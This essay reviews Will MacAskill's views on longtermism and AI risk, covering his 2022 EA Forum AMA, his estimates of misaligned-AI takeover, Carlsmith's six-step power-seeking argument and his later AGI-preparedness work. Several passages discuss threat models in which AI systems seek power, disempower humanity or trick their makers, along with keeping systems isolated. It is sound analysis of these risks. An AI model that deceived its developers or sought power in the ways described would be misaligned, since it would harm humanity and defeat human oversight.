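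The same review gives some support to MacAskill's method of relying on broad trends, because individual forecasters did no better across all the questions than a simple rule that extended the current trend. It also found no clear link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction, so the superforecasters' mistakes about AI don't prove that their 0.38 per cent estimate is too low. Those mistakes do make it hard to use the estimate as strong evidence for his own. In 2025 MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that detailed reasoning about AI had predicted events better than the broad trends he used to rely on.

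### Why AI work was still "ultra-important"

Baumann asked whether the lower estimate made MacAskill more sceptical of AI safety as the main longtermist cause. MacAskill replied that work on AI was still "ultra-important". He said that in one sense it didn't matter whether the risk was 1 or 20 per cent, because society was doing far too little in either case. He compared debating the figure to arguing about whether a carbon tax should be $50 or $200 when the actual tax is much too low.

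Even a 1 per cent chance of killing the 7.5 billion people he mentioned to Wiblin amounts to 75 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. On either estimate, then, society as a whole should spend much more on safety.

The difference matters more to a small group choosing where to put its next dollar or researcher. If AI is twenty times less dangerous, other projects become more competitive. MacAskill mentioned preventing war, improving governance, doing research on longtermism, and investing money or building a movement for later use. In the interview he added preventing totalitarianism, which he thought could become permanent even without AGI. He suggested that a dictator could raise a thousand clones of himself, give them an intense moral education, and choose the most loyal as his successor.

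The case for saving also depended on whether the present century was uniquely important. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), posted on 3 September, argued that longtermists were too ready to believe it was. If humanity might last a million centuries, the starting odds for any one of them are about one in a million, and it would take strong evidence to overcome that. MacAskill told Wiblin that he still put the probability below 10 per cent. A low existential risk wouldn't settle the matter, since a century could be dangerous without being special if every later century was just as dangerous.

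The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his later paper on the question concludes that the case for investing now and giving later remains strong. MacAskill conceded in the interview that effective altruists might already be doing this by accident, since Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's main funders, was spending less each year than he expected its assets to earn.

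## The EA Forum session of August 2022: longtermism and AI

MacAskill opened his second AMA on the EA Forum on 16 August 2022, the day *What We Owe the Future* came out in the United States. He invited questions about the book, effective altruism, philosophy, "fire raves, or whatever you like", and promised to find a couple of hours the following week to answer them. He wrote that the book's main aim was to introduce longtermism to a broader audience.

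One reader asked whether he spoke as a representative of longtermism or as an independent scholar. MacAskill replied that he saw himself as speaking only for himself, but he knew people would take his words as the movement's view. He didn't know what to do about this and asked for advice. The question matters most for his answers on AI, because he was more optimistic than many other longtermists.

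### The book's argument

In an interview published the day before, *Will MacAskill on what we owe the future* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he gave the core argument as three premises:

- Future people matter morally.
- There could be enormous numbers of them.
- People alive today can make a difference to their lives.

For the first premise, he imagines a hiker who drops some glass on a trail. If someone will cut themselves on it in a hundred years, the delay is no excuse for leaving it there. For the second, he starts from the lifespan of a typical mammal species. Even if humanity lasted only that long, it would have hundreds of thousands of years left, and there would be about 1,000 future people for every person alive now.

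The third premise is the hardest to defend, since most of what people do has no effect that lasts for thousands of years. Extinction is an exception because it is irreversible. MacAskill's other exception is value lock-in, in which one ideology takes control and persists for an extremely long time. He gave the example of ancient China in Ferriss's *Will MacAskill of Effective Altruism Fame*, an interview from earlier that month. The Qin emperor tried to make Legalism, a ruthless philosophy of state power, last 10,000 years, but his regime fell after 14 years. The Han dynasty then made Confucianism the official ideology, and it lasted about 2,000 years.

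Preventing extinction for the sake of future people makes sense only if it is a loss when happy people never come to exist. Improving lasting values doesn't depend on that assumption, because it helps people who will exist anyway.

MacAskill said in the AMA that the book defends the "weak" form of longtermism, which makes future generations a key priority, rather than the strong form, which makes them the most important one. He told 80,000 Hours that he was much less confident of the strong form and that the difference hardly mattered in practice. He guessed that society spent about 0.1 per cent of its resources on the long-term future, and said he would be "a very happy man" if the figure reached 1 per cent.

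In the same interview, Rob Wiblin objected that nobody can learn from results that arrive thousands of years later. MacAskill called this a great objection, but replied that people who hand out bed nets have the same problem, because saving a life also has unknown effects on the distant future. He added that people who reason carefully towards a goal should do at least a little better than chance. The comparison with bed nets holds only for someone who already thinks the distant effects matter most, because a donor who cares about the children the nets protect can find out quite well whether nets work.

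He also answered the worry Srinivasan had raised in 2015 about minute chances of saving an enormous future. He admitted that philosophers have no good theory of what to do in such cases. But he put the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic this century at about 0.5 per cent, roughly a person's lifetime risk of dying in a car crash, which people consider worth reducing by wearing seat belts. One donor's effect on the extinction risk would be far smaller, but MacAskill thought people should judge the whole group's effort, as they would with a protest march, and then ask whether their share of it was worthwhile.

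### Four reasons for optimism about AI

A reader who had heard MacAskill on another podcast asked why he was relatively optimistic that people could create aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its makers intend. MacAskill warned that a brief reply could not do the question justice, and gave four reasons:

- AI itself, including language models, would help a lot with AI safety.
- Society is very averse to risk from new technologies, and governments are happy to slow their introduction.
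- He was comparatively sceptical of an extremely fast takeoff and of AGI arriving very soon, though he thought both were possible and that much of the risk lay there.
- The arguments that alignment is extremely hard had not convinced him.

He added that this didn't mean everything was fine, but he was certainly not on the "death with dignity" train. The phrase comes from a post Yudkowsky published in early April 2022. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem and that people should aim to die with more dignity, by which he meant doing whatever slightly improved the odds of survival.

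The second and third reasons depend on each other. MacAskill expected society to respond strongly as AGI came closer, but laws and safety standards take years to develop. Society's caution therefore offers the least protection if AI advances very quickly, and he thought much of the risk lay in that scenario. He was optimistic largely because he thought such a rapid advance was unlikely.

He had sounded less sceptical about near-term AGI when he spoke to Ferriss two weeks earlier. He said AI was more likely to bring a completely transformative development in the 2020s than in the 2030s or 2040s. He roughly estimated that the largest AI systems used about as much computing power as a honeybee's brain, and he saw a decent chance that they would match the human brain in something like ten years. This is compatible with his answer in the AMA, because a transformative development could be more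 likely in the 2020s than in any other decade and still be unlikely to happen then.

AI has since progressed fast enough that his scepticism looks too strong. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. People still disagree about what counts as AGI, but in 2022 the possibility that it would arrive within a decade deserved a good deal of weight.

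His claim about society's caution has held up only somewhat better. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but the laboratories did not pause. Governments have since acted, mostly by requiring companies to disclose information. California's law on the most advanced AI, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires a company to get permission before training a more powerful model. MacAskill was right to expect a response, but these laws fall far short of governments happily slowing the technology down.

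He explained to Ferriss how AI might help with safety. Developers could keep advanced systems off the internet and train them only to answer questions. They could run a dozen of these, none aware of the others, and ask them all how to build the next generation safely. MacAskill found it speculative to think, as some people do, that a much cleverer system would use its answers to trick its makers. He pointed out that language models only produced text and didn't try to do things in the world. That reassurance is weaker now, because the leading models also work as agents that carry out long tasks on computers. Developers could still choose to keep some systems isolated for safety research.

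On the difficulty of alignment, MacAskill recommended Garfinkel's review of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The report multiplies the probabilities of six steps:

1. By 2070, people can build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at tasks that bring power.
2. They have strong incentives to do so.
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that only look safe.
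4. Some of the unsafe systems seek power and do over a trillion dollars of damage.
5. They permanently disempower humanity.
6. This is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith first put the risk at about 5 per cent, and by May 2022 had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. So a person can doubt that alignment is extremely hard, as MacAskill did, and still think the danger is serious.

### A 3 per cent chance of takeover

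MacAskill gave no probability in the AMA, but a note at the back of the book puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI this century at around 3 per cent. He told 80,000 Hours that there was about an even chance that such a takeover would kill people rather than only disempower them:

0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent.

The takeover figure alone is at least three times the total existential risk he had given in 2019. He still thought he was much more likely to die of cancer, a risk he put at about 20 per cent.

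In the same note, MacAskill gave a 30 per cent chance that economic growth becomes faster than exponential this century, perhaps because of AI, and a 35 per cent chance that it stagnates. If nearly all of the fast growth comes from AI, and the 3 per cent for takeover is additional, he put the chance of transformative AI at about one in three. The risk of takeover if such AI arrives would then be 3 ÷ 33, or about 9 per cent, which is also the risk that someone should have assigned if they were certain transformative AI would come this century but otherwise agreed with him.

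Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters whose AI predictions Future Matters covered that September, put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81 per cent and the chance of a misaligned takeover at 25 per cent. Together, these figures imply about a 31 per cent chance of takeover if transformative AI arrives. The group therefore thought transformative AI much more likely than MacAskill did, and much more dangerous if it came.

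### Why the book did not rank its recommendations

A reader of the book could easily miss all this, because the estimates are in a note and the main text treats AI alongside pandemics, war, climate change and stagnation. In the AMA, Alexander Berger, one of the leaders of Open Philanthropy, raised the book's lack of priorities. MacAskill agreed that this made it less useful to effective altruists. He said he had written chapters 2 to 7 for someone who thought it crazy to think anyone could improve the long-term future. Telling a convinced reader what to do first would "take another few books", one of them solely on the size of the risk from AI, and the advice might soon go out of date.

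Another reader asked how MacAskill would have written the book for effective altruists. He said it would have had "a lot more on AI", more rough calculations and more on priorities, and that he would have been more willing to use speculative arguments. The chapters on population ethics and the value of the future were the closest to what he would have written for that audience.

This is a reasonable way to write an introduction, but a reader who wanted to act on the book could finish it with no preference between AI safety and clean energy, then join a local group and discover that most longtermists there thought AI was by far the bigger priority. One critic on the forum predicted that about a quarter of people who came to the movement this way would feel misled.

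### Whether to talk about extinction instead

Some effective altruists thought the book started from the wrong idea. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the case in April 2022 in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (Alexander, 2022). He cited a report that estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052. He argued that if AI might kill "you and everyone you know", nobody needs to hear about the year 30,000 to start worrying.

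Alexander also thought that longtermists and thoughtful people concerned only with the next century would rarely disagree in practice. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing an apocalypse saves about 7,000 present-day lives in expectation. Saving that many through the best health charities would cost about $30 million, and he thought the same money spent on existential risk could probably reduce the risk by much more than one in a million. On those numbers, the work is worth funding even if future generations are given no weight.

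MacAskill linked to his reply when he opened the AMA. He was happy for people to promote both longtermism and reducing extinction risk and see which caught on, but he preferred longtermism because it described his goal, while reducing extinction risk was only a means to it. People who learn only the means can go wrong when circumstances change. His example was that people told to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken, and so cause more animals to suffer.

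He saw three ways this could happen with AI. People might ignore the danger that someone uses well-aligned AI to lock in bad values, a danger he thought accounted for a large share of the value the future could lose. They might accept a small risk of death for the chance of digital immortality, and try to speed AI up. Or AI might progress slowly for a decade, and people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would drift away.

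Much of the disagreement is about probabilities. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that reducing these risks was extremely worthwhile even for someone who cared only about the next century. But if the chance of AI takeover was 3 per cent, he did not think it would be the best thing such a person could do. If the chance was 25 or 35 per cent, Alexander's simpler message would be enough for almost anyone.

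MacAskill also doubted that the simpler message was more persuasive. In tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. Rethink Priorities also asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten dangers, and AI came last.

A count of newspaper comments gives another rough indication of public opinion. The month after the New York Times published MacAskill's essay on longtermism, a forum member read about 300 of the comments beneath it and sorted them by theme. The main results were:

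| Theme | Comments |
|---|---|
| Sceptical of longtermism or of humanity's future | 60 |
| Generally positive | 42 |
| Our broken culture prevents long-term thinking | 20 |
| The idea is nothing new | 17 |
| We are completely doomed | 16 |
| Predicting the future is hard | 7 |
| Potential people matter far less than present ones | 3 |

It is unclear whether the 60 sceptical comments include the more specific complaints. If they do, sceptics outnumbered supporters by about three to two, and if not, by about three to one. One person chose the categories and sorted the comments. That person warned that these commenters were probably older and more liberal than the public, and that satisfied readers might not have commented.

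Hardly any commenters rejected the premise that future people matter. Far more doubted that anyone could or would help them, which suggests that MacAskill was right to spend most of the book on that doubt. Many commenters also took the essay to be about the environment, and very few mentioned AI or bioweapons.

### His work on AI since the book

MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research group he co-founded to study the transition to superintelligent AI. It is separate from the similarly named foundation he ran in 2022. On his website, he calls his subject "AGI preparedness", which means working out what challenges rapid AI progress will bring and what people should do about them now.

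MacAskill's main statement of this view is *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, a March 2025 paper with Moorhouse. They argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Even if computing power stops growing, algorithms improve more slowly and AI never enters a loop of improving itself, they still expect something like a century's progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers. MacAskill thought this would probably begin in three to seven years.

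The paper's challenges include new weapons of mass destruction, dictatorships that rely on AI, races to grab resources in space, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. Alignment solves none of these by itself, since an obedient system could serve a dictator. MacAskill had already told Ferriss in 2022 that this danger was one of the two scenarios that worried him most, along with misaligned AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that people can't always leave these problems for later AI systems to solve, which qualifies his hope that AI would help.

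MacAskill had told 80,000 Hours that he rejected the argument that growth should slow because technology was outrunning society's wisdom. A reader of the 2022 AMA asked him why, and he didn't reply. By 2025 he was warning that people would face consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession, which is much the same worry. He told 80,000 Hours that year that nobody had a vision of a good society in which humans live alongside trillions of AI beings, and that he had "no clue" what it would look like.

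On 17 March 2025 he returned to the EA Forum for a two-hour symposium that opened a week of debate on whether to concentrate on preventing extinction or on improving the futures in which humanity survives. He had already stressed the latter in his reply to Alexander. In a comment on the EA Forum, he wrote that Forethought's researchers disagreed about the risk of AI takeover and about whether this focus on better futures was completely mistaken. He also advised people who cared only about alignment to work elsewhere.

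That October, MacAskill (2025) urged the movement, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, to work on the neglected problems of AGI preparedness and to favour honest discussion over a "PR mentality". In 2022 he had defended his book's framing partly with message tests, and had kept his own estimate of the risk from AI in a note.

In March 2026 MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson published *The importance of AI character*, on the values and dispositions of AI systems, and a second piece arguing that AI should sometimes actively promote the good of society, according to Forethought's list of his articles. In an interview recorded that February, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he discussed why a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single country or company building it alone.
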